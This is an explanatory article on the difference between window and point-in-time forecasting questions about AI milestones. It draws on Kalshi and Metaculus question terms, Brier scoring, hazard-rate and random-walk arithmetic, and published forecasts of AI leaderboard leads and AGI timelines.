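# Window and Point-in-Time Questions in Forecasting AI Capability Milestones

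## What the two kinds of question ask

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a checkable answer, and forecasters respond with probabilities. Websites such as Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points, and prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, carry many questions on AI milestones. A typical one is whether a model will reach some score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Every such question needs a time limit, which takes two main forms. A window question resolves Yes if an event happens at any time between two stated dates. A point-in-time question concerns the state or value of something on one stated date.

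A forecaster might ask two questions about lab B's AI model, which is second on a public leaderboard in March. "Will lab B's model top the leaderboard at any time before December 31?" is a window question. "Will it be top on December 31?" is a point-in-time question. If lab B releases a new model in June, leads for five weeks and then loses first place for good, the answer to the window question is Yes and the answer to the point-in-time question is No. The window question should therefore usually get a higher probability, by a margin that depends on how often the lead changes.

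Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, has written terms for both kinds of question. Its *TOPAI* contract pays out if a named organisation has the top-ranked language model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, on any day after the contract's launch and before a set date. The check takes place each day at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time. Its *TOPMODEL* contract pays out if a named model is in first place at 10:00 a.m. on the set date. A tie for first place doesn't count under TOPAI, but TOPMODEL breaks ties by higher score, then more votes, then earlier release. Because TOPAI covers only the days before the set date, a model that first takes the lead on the morning of December 31 would win a TOPMODEL contract for that date but would not count toward its maker's TOPAI contract with the same date.

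The format also changes what the probabilities for rival labs can add up to. The US brokerage Robinhood has a market page, *Best AI at the end of 2025*, on which company will have the top-ranked model on December 31, 2025. The page also lists the question "Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?" Only one company can win the first question, so the probabilities across companies cannot add up to more than 100%. Three companies can each lead at some point in the year, so the probabilities for the second question can add up to 200% or more.

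### Date questions and mixed forms

A date question asks when an event will happen and takes a probability distribution over dates as the answer. On Metaculus, for example, forecasters answer "When will humans land on Mars?" by shaping a curve over a range of dates. The share of the curve before a given deadline is the forecaster's answer to the window question with that deadline, so a single date question yields many window forecasts. However, the range must have an end date. In a Metaculus question about when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, the range ended at March 29, 2022. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date.

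Point-in-time questions can ask for a number or compare a number with a threshold. Kalshi (2024) filed terms for a contract on the gap in leaderboard points between the best OpenAI model and the best Google model on a set date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a benchmark for forecasting systems that contains many point-in-time questions. Each of these asks whether a data series, such as an economic statistic, will be higher or lower than today's value on one of eight later dates, from 7 to 3,650 days ahead. The forecaster estimates P(Y(r) > v), where Y(r) is the value on the resolution date r and v is the value today. The values of Y between today and r don't affect the answer.

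A question about the highest score that any model reaches before a date combines the two kinds. Its answer is a number read on one day, as with a point-in-time question, but that number depends on the whole window because a running best never falls. With a threshold added, it is equivalent to a window question, since the best score recorded by December 31 exceeds 90% exactly when some model has scored above 90% by December 31. Metaculus used this form for inflation, asking for the highest annualised growth in core US consumer prices during 2021. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* likewise depends on the leaderboard scores of AI models throughout a window, checked every morning.

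A question about the number of events in a window also mixes the two kinds. The number of AI incidents a database will list for 2027 is final only when the year is over, but every month contributes to it. The count also cannot fall unless someone revises the records, so "at least one incident" is an ordinary window question, and "at least twenty incidents" is a window question about the twentieth incident.

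Windows can also move. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* gives the example of whether Chinese forces will fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea in the next six months. The six months always begin with the following month, so forecasters in effect face a new question at the end of each month. The forecasting site Foretell had previously re-issued its questions, and one had reached its fourth version.

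A question's wording has to make its type plain. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require the text to state the date or period and offer a model wording for each type. A point-in-time question "resolves as the value of X on January 1, 2040, according to source Y", while a window question "resolves as Yes if X happens before January 1, 2040". The words "on" and "before" distinguish the two. The word "by" is less reliable. Metaculus' usual forms include both "Will (event) X happen by (date) Y?", where "by" marks the end of a window, and "What will the value or quantity of X be by (date) Y?", where most readers will take it to mean a single day.

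A question's title can also be of one type and its resolution criteria of the other. One Metaculus question, preserved in a dataset on Hugging Face, had a title about whether the Gulf of Mexico would become the "Gulf of America" on the US National Map before March 1, 2025. Its criteria depended on the name in use on a single date. If the mapmakers had adopted the new name and dropped it before that date, the question would have resolved No even though its title suggested Yes.

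### Opening, closing and resolving a question

A Metaculus question has three dates. Forecasters can submit predictions from the open date and change them until the close date. The resolution date is the day by which the answer should be clear. Metaculus treats it as a non-binding estimate unless the question has to resolve on that day.

The advice on when to close depends on whether the outcome has a schedule. If the answer will come at a known time, as with a contest or a data release, Metaculus recommends closing immediately before that time and resolving just after it. This suits the question of who is top on December 31. If the question is about an event that may or may not happen, the author picks a period of interest and sets the close shortly before its end. That is the usual case for an AI milestone. (Older guidance put the close between half and two-thirds of the way through, because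 of a scoring system that Metaculus has since replaced.)

Metaculus gives separate advice for a process that will start at an unknown time and whose outcome probably doesn't depend on that time, such as a rocket launch. The question closes retroactively, at a moment before the process began, and later forecasts do not count. Metaculus rules this out whenever the timing affects the outcome. "Will lab B's next model enter the leaderboard in first place?" also involves an unknown start time, but a model that ships six months late faces stronger rivals, so the timing probably affects the outcome and retroactive closure would be a mistake.

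Early resolution means settling a question before its scheduled end because the event has already happened or something has ruled it out. Of Kalshi's two leaderboard contracts, only TOPAI allows it. Kalshi ends TOPAI trading at the first 10:00 check after the named organisation takes the lead, or on the day before the set date if that never happens. TOPMODEL contracts trade until the reading on the set date.

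Metaculus closes some questions without an answer and does not score them. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because press reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them, often because an unstated assumption has failed, such as that a data source would keep using the same method. Annulment became a separate option in April 2023.

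A window question can fail if the event happened before the window opened. Metaculus had a question on whether Facebook would, before 2026, add a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, which the question's author did not know, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. AI questions carry the same risk whenever a laboratory may have passed the milestone without much notice, which is a reason to state the window's start date as carefully as its end date.

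### Early Yes, late No

Some researchers sort events by whether they have a schedule. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, call events "time-varying" if they are unscheduled and can happen at more than one point in time, and "time-fixed" if their outcome becomes known at a scheduled time. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, classes technological milestones as time-varying. The labels apply to events, but the wording of a question can change which label fits. A company can launch a product on any day, but Hoga and Lehmann class "Will Apple announce a Virtual Reality headset at WWDC in 2023?" as time-fixed because it ties the launch to a scheduled conference.

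The main practical difference between the formats is therefore that a window question can usually become Yes early but can become No only at the end. In the lab B example, the answer becomes Yes on the first morning that lab B is in the lead, and the question stays open until then or until the last morning of the window.

| Question about the leaderboard | Earliest possible Yes | Earliest possible No |
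|---|---|---|
| Lab B top at any time before December 31 (window) | The first day it leads | The end of the window |
| Lab B top on December 31 (point-in-time) | December 31 | December 31 |
| At least three changes of leader before December 31 (count with a threshold) | The third change | The end of the window |
| Current leader stays top through December 31 (survival) | December 31 | The first day it loses the lead |

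The last row shows the reverse case, a question about whether something will last. Metaculus once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% before then, and the question resolved No; it could not have resolved Yes until the period ended. The answer that can come early may depend only on which side of an outcome the question names. In an example from Hoga and Lehmann, Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series. After the second game, "Will Alice win the series?" can resolve Yes but not No, while "Will Bob win the series?" can resolve No but not Yes.

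For some events, either a yes or a no can come early. A question about whether a certain person will be a company's next chief executive can be settled at any time, when the company appoints her or someone else. In AI, lab B might close in July, which would end its chances for the year.

Hoga and Lehmann took 2,005 Yes-or-No questions from Metaculus in August 2024 and classified them by hand. They counted 775 as time-fixed. Another 798 could resolve early only as Yes, about four times the 197 that could resolve early only as No. They set aside the remaining 235, either because both answers could come early or because the moment of resolution was unclear.

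### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events to which she gives 30% occur. She can meet this standard without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 798 early-Yes questions that Hoga and Lehmann counted, 25.8% resolved Yes, so someone who answered 26% to every one of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

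A scoring rule also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast G, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome X, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

(X − G)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that lab B has a 30% chance of being top on December 31. If she reports 0.3, she will score 0.49 if the answer is Yes and 0.09 if it is No, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 0.5 instead, her expected score is 0.25. If she reports 0.1, it is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, which is also 0.25.

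The truth wins at any probability, and a line of algebra shows why. If the forecaster's true probability is p, her expected score is p(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (G − p)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, which she cannot change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when G equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and the constant answer of 26% above would have scored about 0.19. On a different set of questions, those that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports 0.108 for its Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus awards points by a logarithmic rule, which Hoga and Lehmann note is also proper.

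The algebra assumes that the forecaster values a score equally whether it arrives in March or December. Timing can't affect her forecast on a point-in-time question, because both outcomes are scored on the same day. But a window question is scored early only if it resolves Yes, which gives an impatient forecaster a reason to report too high a probability.

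## How the two probabilities are related

The window question about lab B deserved the higher probability because a lab can take first place and lose it again. The same reasoning applies to any quantity that changes over time, such as a company's market share. Let X(t) be the quantity at time t, and let c be a threshold. The first-passage time T is the first moment X reaches c. A window question with deadline d asks whether T ≤ d, and a point-in-time question asks whether X(d) ≥ c.

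If X is at or above c on day d, it must have reached c on that day or earlier. So whenever the answer to the point-in-time question is Yes, the answer to the window question is Yes too, which means that

P(T ≤ d) ≥ P(X(d) ≥ c)

The rule holds only if the window includes day d itself, which the window of Kalshi's TOPAI contract does not.

The gap between the two sides is the probability that X reaches c and is back below it on day d. It often helps to write the relation as a product:

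P(X(d) ≥ c) = P(T ≤ d) × P(X(d) ≥ c | T ≤ d)

The last factor is the chance that X is at or above the threshold on the final day, given that it got there at some point in the window. Suppose a forecaster gives lab B a 60% chance of leading at some time this year, and a 50% chance of leading on December 31 if it does. She should then give the point-in-time question 30%. If she gives 35% to the window question and 40% to the point-in-time question, she has contradicted herself, because leading on December 31 counts as leading at some time this year.

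When X cannot fall, the last factor is 1 and the two probabilities are equal. The main case is a running best. If M(t) is the highest value X has taken up to time t, then T ≤ d exactly when M(d) ≥ c.

For questions about whether something will last, the inequality is reversed. A lab that stays top all year is also top on December 31, so the probability that it stays top all year can't exceed the probability that it is top on that day.

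### A quantity that moves at random

The standard model of a quantity with no trend is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. Its change over any period is normally distributed, with mean zero and variance proportional to the period's length. For this process, the last factor in the product is exactly one half, a result known as the reflection principle.

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Reflection Principle* (2013) starts from the moment when the walk B first reaches a level a above its starting point. From then on, the walk behaves like a new random walk that starts at a, whatever happened before. It is as likely to finish above a as below it. Half of the paths that touch a by day d therefore finish above it, and no path can finish above a without touching it, so

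P(M(d) ≥ a) = 2 × P(B(d) ≥ a)

The name comes from taking the part of a path after it first touches level a and reflecting it across that level. The new path is just as likely as the original, so each path that finishes above a has a partner that finishes below.

Suppose a company has 20% of a market, its share has no trend, and the standard deviation of the change over a year is five percentage points. The normal distribution gives a 15.9% chance that the share is at least 25%, one standard deviation above its current level, on the last day of the year. The chance that it reaches 25% at some point during the year is 31.7%. For a threshold of 30%, two standard deviations above, the chances are 2.3% and 4.6%.

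Bhaskara and Jerfy (2026), in *Public Opinion as an Option*, tested a trading strategy on Kalshi contracts about the price of Bitcoin, including the window question "Will BTC max reach $100k+ by Dec 31 2024?" Until the price touches the target, they use a point-in-time formula, which estimates the probability that the price will be above the target on the last day. Once it touches, they set the probability to 100%. If the price is one dollar short of the target with months to go, their formula gives less than 50%, although the price is almost certain to touch the target. They chose this formula on purpose because the correct one is more sensitive to its inputs, but the simpler one makes a fairly priced Yes contract look about twice as expensive as it should be.

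The factor of two holds only when there is no trend. With a threshold one standard deviation away and a steady upward trend that would by itself bring the quantity exactly to the threshold on the last day, the point-in-time probability is 50% and the window probability is 67%, a ratio of only 1.3. With a downward trend of the same size, the probabilities are 2.3% and 9.0%, a ratio of about four. The choice of format therefore matters less when the quantity is rising steadily and most when it is falling.

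The two probabilities also behave differently over long periods. A random walk without a trend eventually reaches any level, so the window probability approaches 100% as the deadline moves out, while the point-in-time probability approaches only 50%. With the downward trend above, the window probability levels off at 13.5% and the point-in-time probability approaches zero. MIT OpenCourseWare also gives the formula for the 13.5% limit.

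The reflection principle also assumes continuous monitoring. A resolver who checks once a month will miss any crossing that reverses between checks. For the threshold one standard deviation away, twelve monthly checks lower the window probability from 31.7% to about 24%, while daily checks lower it only to about 30%. If the resolver checks only on the last day, the window question is the same as the point-in-time question, and its probability is 15.9%.

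### A lead that changes hands

Leaderboard positions jump when a laboratory releases a model, so a random walk describes them poorly. A simpler model has two states, in front and not in front. Suppose, for illustration, that lab B is not in front today, and that it takes the lead at a rate of 0.15 a month when behind and loses it at a rate of 0.35 a month when in front. On average, it waits 6.7 months for the lead (1/0.15) and then keeps it for 2.9 months (1/0.35).

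Only the first rate matters for the window question. The probability that lab B leads at some time in the next 12 months is

1 − e^(−0.15 × 12) = 83%

For the point-in-time question both rates matter. Let p(t) be the probability that lab B is in front after t months. It gains from the futures in which lab B is behind and loses from those in which it is ahead:

dp/dt = 0.15 × (1 − p) − 0.35 × p

Starting from p = 0, the solution is

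p(t) = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.5t))

After 12 months this is about 30%. The 0.3 is the share of time that lab B spends in front in the long run, 0.15/(0.15 + 0.35).

| Months from now | Lab B has led at some time (window) | Lab B leads on that day (point-in-time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 36% | 23% |
| 6 | 59% | 29% |
| 12 | 83% | 30% |
| 24 | 97% | 30% |

The question format hardly matters over one month, because lab B has little time to take the lead and lose it again, but it matters a great deal over a year. The point-in-time probability barely changes after six months, and by then the starting position has little effect on it. If lab B were in front today, its chance of being in front a year from now would still be only 30%, and its chance of staying in front for the whole year would be 1.5%.

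The window probability also depends on how often the lead changes. If both rates doubled, lab B would still spend 30% of the time in front, and its chance of leading on the last day would still be 30%. But its chance of leading at some time in the year would rise from 83% to 97%. A forecaster who knows only how strong the labs are can therefore answer the point-in-time question but not the window question.

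In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted how often the lead changed on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index from then through June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

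Those 17 changes in about 28 months come to roughly 0.6 a month, which is higher than the rate of 0.35 a month at which lab B loses its lead. But Epoch counted changes in the leading model, and a new model can replace an earlier one from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98. In a question about companies, these count as a single lead of 194 days. A forecaster who applied the rate for models to companies would expect too many changes of leader.

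Some of the changes are also small. Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change, even if it is within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The raw count is the right one for a question that resolves on the published ranking, but a forecaster who wants to know how often a model clearly overtakes the rest should expect fewer changes.

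### How probability grows with the length of the window

The 0.15 in the leaderboard example is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineers' association, defines it as

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which F is growing. Adding up the hazard from the start of the window to the deadline gives a total H(d), and the window probability is

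P(T ≤ d) = 1 − e^(−H(d))

A constant hazard rate makes it simple to convert a probability from one window length to another. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of happening within 12 months, and so a 70% chance of not happening. The chance of it not happening is the same in each six-month period, and the two chances multiply to 70%. Each is therefore √0.7, or 83.7%, so the probability of the milestone within six months is 16.3%. Halving 30% gives 15%, which is too low. Two periods at 15% each give only 27.75% over the year, because the second period counts only if the milestone did not happen in the first.

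In general, if the probability over n months is p, the probability over m months is

1 − (1 − p)^(m/n)

Scaling a probability in proportion to the length of the window causes negligible error when the probability is small, but serious error when it is large. A 3% chance over a year is a 1.5% chance over six months by either method, but a 90% chance over a year is a 68% chance over six months, not 45%. If a window has a 30% chance, doubling its length gives 51% rather than 60%, and quadrupling it gives 76% rather than an impossible 120%. Forecasters often pay too little attention to the length of the window, so the rule is a useful check.

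The probability for a window question cannot fall as its deadline moves later, because an event that happens by March has also happened by December. The probability for a point-in-time question can rise or fall as its date moves later. In the leaderboard example, moving the date from six months away to twelve raised the probability by only about one percentage point, and would have lowered it if lab B had started in front.

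Traders mostly price later deadlines at least as high as earlier ones. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) compared contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market, that asked the same question about a geopolitical conflict with different deadlines. A later deadline traded more than two cents on the dollar below an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days they examined.

One set of contracts asked whether the United States would strike Iran by various dates in 2026. On February 21, a week before the strike, the price was 0.20 for February 28, 0.63 for March 31 and 0.75 for December 31. Scaling down the December price at a constant rate would have given only 3% by February 28 and 15% by March 31. Traders evidently thought a strike on any given day was far more likely in the coming weeks than later in the year. Their prices imply a hazard rate of about 3.2% a day for the first week,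 2.5% a day for March and 0.14% a day after that.

Probabilities for two or more deadlines can also be used to estimate the probability for any date between them. Fan and colleagues assume a constant rate from each deadline to the next, which gives about 45% for March 15. They used the method to forecast whether an event would happen within seven days, and compared it with the price of the first contract whose deadline lay at least seven days away. That contract also pays out if the event happens after the seven days but before its deadline, so its price overstates the seven-day probability. The contract price had a Brier score of 0.062, against 0.033 for the estimate from the whole set of deadlines.

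The same study offers some support for a constant rate as a default. The researchers took the price of the latest deadline in each set, spread that probability over the whole period at a constant daily rate, and checked how well this predicted when events happened. The market's prices for earlier deadlines reduced the timing error by only 9%, with an uncertainty range from −7% to 26%, so the advantage may not be real. A curve fitted to how quickly similar past events had happened did worse than the constant rate. But the study covered strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic events, which have no equivalent of the steady improvement in AI models.

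*ForesightFlow* (2026), which also covers deadline contracts on prediction markets, describes the constant rate as "a deliberately weak baseline". A constant rate can fail badly when a question covers events with different timing. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) reports that a single rate for regulatory decisions averaged over two patterns of timing and fitted neither, and suggests separating announcements from formal decisions. A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI products by estimating one rate from both announcements and public releases.

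### When the rate rises

For many AI milestones, the hazard rate rises over the window, so a constant rate is the wrong default. Suppose the best model scores 40% on a benchmark and the threshold is 90%. The next release has almost no chance of reaching the threshold, but a release a year later may have a good chance if capabilities keep improving. Most of the probability therefore lies near the end of the window.

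A simple version starts the hazard at zero and lets it grow in proportion to the time elapsed. The total hazard then grows with the square of the time. If the probability over 12 months is again 30%, the probability over m months is

1 − 0.7^((m/12)²)

| Length of window | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| 6 months | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| 12 months | 30% | 30% |
| 24 months | 51% | 76% |

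Two forecasters can therefore agree on the chance for this year and disagree widely about the next. With the rising rate, the first six months account for only 8.5 of the 30 percentage points, so not reaching the milestone by June is weaker evidence against it than it would be at a constant rate. The rising rate also means the milestone is much more likely to arrive in the second year than in the first. This rate can't be right for every milestone, since progress may stall short of the threshold, and a forecaster who gives some weight to a stall should use a rate that rises less steeply.

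Published forecasts with two clear deadlines show which pattern a forecaster has in mind. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. By this he meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds a figure of 30% "by 2027".

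Whether the implied hazard rate rises or falls depends on what "by 2027" means. If it means by the end of that year, the two numbers imply a rate of about 1.8% a month from May 2026, when Clark was writing, and 4.7% a month during 2028. One would expect such an increase from someone who extrapolates improving benchmarks. If it means before 2027 begins, the rate is about 4.5% a month for the rest of 2026 and then falls to 2.3%.

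New models also arrive on separate dates, so the real hazard is close to zero on most days and high on a few. A smooth curve averages over these differences, which is good enough for a one-year window with many releases but not for a six-week window that may or may not include a particular model's launch. For the shorter window, the forecaster should multiply the chance that the launch falls inside it by the chance that the model reaches the threshold.

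### Which AI quantities can fall

Whether any of this makes the format important depends on whether the quantity can fall, and by how much.

| Quantity | Can it fall? | Window probability compared with point-in-time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI system has ever proved a given theorem | No | Equal |
| Best score so far on a fixed benchmark | No | Equal |
| Number of incidents recorded since a start date | No | Equal |
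| Share of businesses that use AI | Yes | Slightly higher if use is growing steadily |
| A company's market share | Yes | Higher, about double if there is no trend |
| Which lab leads a ranking | Yes | Often much higher over a long window |
| Whether the public can use a named model | Yes, if the company withdraws it | Higher if withdrawal is likely |

A small change of wording can move a topic from one group to the other. The share of a fixed group of people who have ever used a chatbot cannot fall, but the share who used one last month can. A lab's best score on a benchmark cannot fall, but its rank can if another lab overtakes it. For a model not yet available to the public, "Will it become available before December 31?" and "Will it be available on December 31?" differ only if the company might release it and then withdraw it. For an old model that the company plans to retire, the window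 question may be trivial because people can already use the model, but the point-in-time question is not.

A published estimate can fall even when the quantity it measures cannot. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the results for recent AI models by up to 20%. An estimate of ten hours could therefore have become eight hours without any change in the AI model. If the threshold were nine hours, a question about whether any value published in the window reached it would resolve Yes, but a question about the value on a date after the correction could resolve No.

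Revisions can also change which model was in the lead. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch's index ranked the model first with 161 points, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The table that accompanies Epoch's count of leading models gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.29 points and Claude Fable 5 161.00, and the count lists GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader. A question about whether an Anthropic model would top the index that month would have resolved Yes under the ranking ProPakistani described and No under the later table.

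## How soon each kind of question gives a signal

People often choose a window question because it can resolve early. How much time that saves depends on how likely the event is. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of happening within 12 months, at a constant hazard rate. If it happens in that time, it takes 5.6 months on average. But the question has a 70% chance of staying open for all 12 months, so the average wait is 0.3 × 5.6 + 0.7 × 12, or 10.1 months. If the milestone has a 90% chance, the average wait is 4.7 months.

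For a window of n months and a probability p, the average wait at a constant rate is

n × p / (−ln(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The wait is longer if the hazard rate rises. The last column below uses the same rising rate as the earlier table of window lengths.

| Probability of Yes within 12 months | Average wait, constant rate | Average wait, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4 months | 11.6 months |
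| 30% | 10.1 months | 10.7 months |
| 50% | 8.7 months | 9.7 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 8.2 months |
| 90% | 4.7 months | 6.8 months |

Early resolution therefore saves much time only when the event is likely. Someone who writes window questions on milestones that each have a 10% chance should expect to wait almost as long for answers as with point-in-time questions about the window's last day.

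### Watching a point-in-time forecast

A point-in-time question cannot resolve before its date, but the forecast can change every day, so anyone who follows it learns something earlier. How much they learn depends on how long changes in the underlying measure last. The table gives lab B's chance of leading on December 31 if it leads today and if it doesn't, using the same rates as the leaderboard example.

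| Months until December 31 | Lab B is in front today | Lab B is behind today |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 33% | 29% |
| 3 | 46% | 23% |
| 1 | 72% | 12% |

If lab B takes the lead a year before this question's date, that news barely helps to forecast the answer, because the lead will probably change hands again before then. Most of the signal comes in the last three months.

Market share can give an earlier signal. The company in the random-walk example had 20% of a market and a 16% chance of having at least 25% at the end of the year. If its share rises to 22% in the first month, that chance goes up to about 27%, since a gain in a random walk has no tendency to reverse.

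Good forecasters also get more from early evidence. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, predicted which events would happen as reliably from 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did from 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### When a deadline passes without the event

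A window question that stays open gives information too, though more slowly. The clearest way to see this is with nested deadlines, where forecasters answer the same question for several end dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2026, 25% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028. The first deadline passes and nothing has happened. The futures in which the milestone arrived in 2026 are gone, which leaves 90% of the original probability. Of that 90%, 15 points lie in 2027 and 20 in 2028. Her new probabilities should be

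(25 − 10) / 90 = 17% by the end of 2027

(45 − 10) / 90 = 39% by the end of 2028

If 2027 also passes without the milestone, the probability for the end of 2028 falls to (45 − 25) / 75, or 27%. All the new numbers follow from her old ones, so she needs no new opinion about AI.

A forecaster who keeps the same number as time passes without the event has also raised her estimate for the time that remains. If she still says 25% for the end of 2027 after the first deadline has passed, she must have seen something that raised her estimate from 17%. Similarly, if she gave 30% to a 12-month window and still gives 30% after six months without the event, she now thinks the event is about twice as likely in any given month as she did at the start, assuming a constant rate. Her original forecast implied only a 16% chance for the remaining six months. With the rising rate in the table above, six months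 without the event would have lowered her forecast only to 23%, so less new evidence would justify 30%.

Time passing without the event lowers a forecast more when the forecaster is unsure of the rate. Suppose she thinks a milestone is equally likely to be close, with a 90% chance of happening within a year, or far off, with a 10% chance. Her overall probability for the year is 50%. Six months without the event are much less likely if the milestone is close, so after six months without it, the probability that it is close falls from 50% to 25%. Her forecast for the remaining six months should then be 21%. If she had been sure of a single constant rate that gave 50% for the year, that forecast would have been 29%.

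This arithmetic helps separate the effect of passing time on a forecast from the effect of news. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, records such a revision. At the start of 2025, the researcher gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, the researcher lowered the estimate to about 15%. At a constant rate, the passing months alone would have lowered it only to about 22%, so most of the drop came from what the researcher had learned about the pace of progress.

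News can also change a forecast much faster than the passage of time does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland on a METR report which estimated that AI had nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Because of the report, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

### Why the Metaculus median moved

Stored copies of Metaculus' long-running date question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) show the median forecast on five dates.

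| Date of copy | Median date for weakly general AI | Distance from copy to median |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | 21.5 months |
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | 19.6 months |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 24.1 months |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | 24.9 months |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10.3 months |

In the roughly 11 months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved about 16 months later. At a constant hazard rate, the median is always the same distance away, so every month without the event moves it a month later. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months. The other five seem to come from forecasters deciding that AI was progressing more slowly than they had thought.

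The forecasters' own curve from August 2025 supports the opposite conclusion. It put a quarter of the probability before January 9, 2026, half before April 19, 2027 and three quarters before June 5, 2030. That is a falling hazard rate with a long tail, as one would expect from people unsure whether the milestone is close or far off. If one deletes the part of the curve before July 26, 2026, and rescales the rest, assuming a constant rate between each pair of quartiles, the new median is in May 2029, 25 months later than the old one. The fact that the milestone had not been reached by July 26, 2026 could therefore explain the whole slip of 16 months and more by itself.

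Either news or forecasters who never came back could have made the milestone seem about nine months nearer over the same period. A forecast from 2025 that nobody has updated still has probability on dates that have passed, which keeps the median too early. Giving recent forecasts extra weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. New people also joined the question, and their views may have differed from those of the earlier forecasters.

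The criteria may also have contributed to the slip. The definition in Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires "a single unified software system". In a prediction market on the same milestone, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because of that requirement and a second requirement involving the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. AI companies have little reason to test a new model on that game. If forecasters came to think nobody would run the test, they would have moved their dates back without expecting any slowdown in AI.

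The newest copy, from October 2026, reverses most of the slip. It shows the Metaculus median at September 3, 2027, almost a year earlier than in July. Some of this change may be a response to AI's results in mathematics. Todd (2026) notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though the proof still awaits formal validation.

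However, the October median needs a correction, because a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed (the lower quartile was September 23, 2026). Some forecasters may have thought that a system had met the criteria but Metaculus had not yet resolved the question. Others had probably not updated old forecasts. For someone who is sure that the milestone has not happened, removing that quarter and rescaling the rest puts the median in the summer of 2028. Anyone who quotes a median from an open date question should first check how much of the probability is in the past.

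### A record that can only rise

A question about a running best gives a signal with every new record, because a record rules out all lower answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys of AI experts and other forecasters, asked such a question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The question used the 80% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives alongside the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is much shorter because the AI has to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time.

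Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the general public's was 3 hours. When the survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

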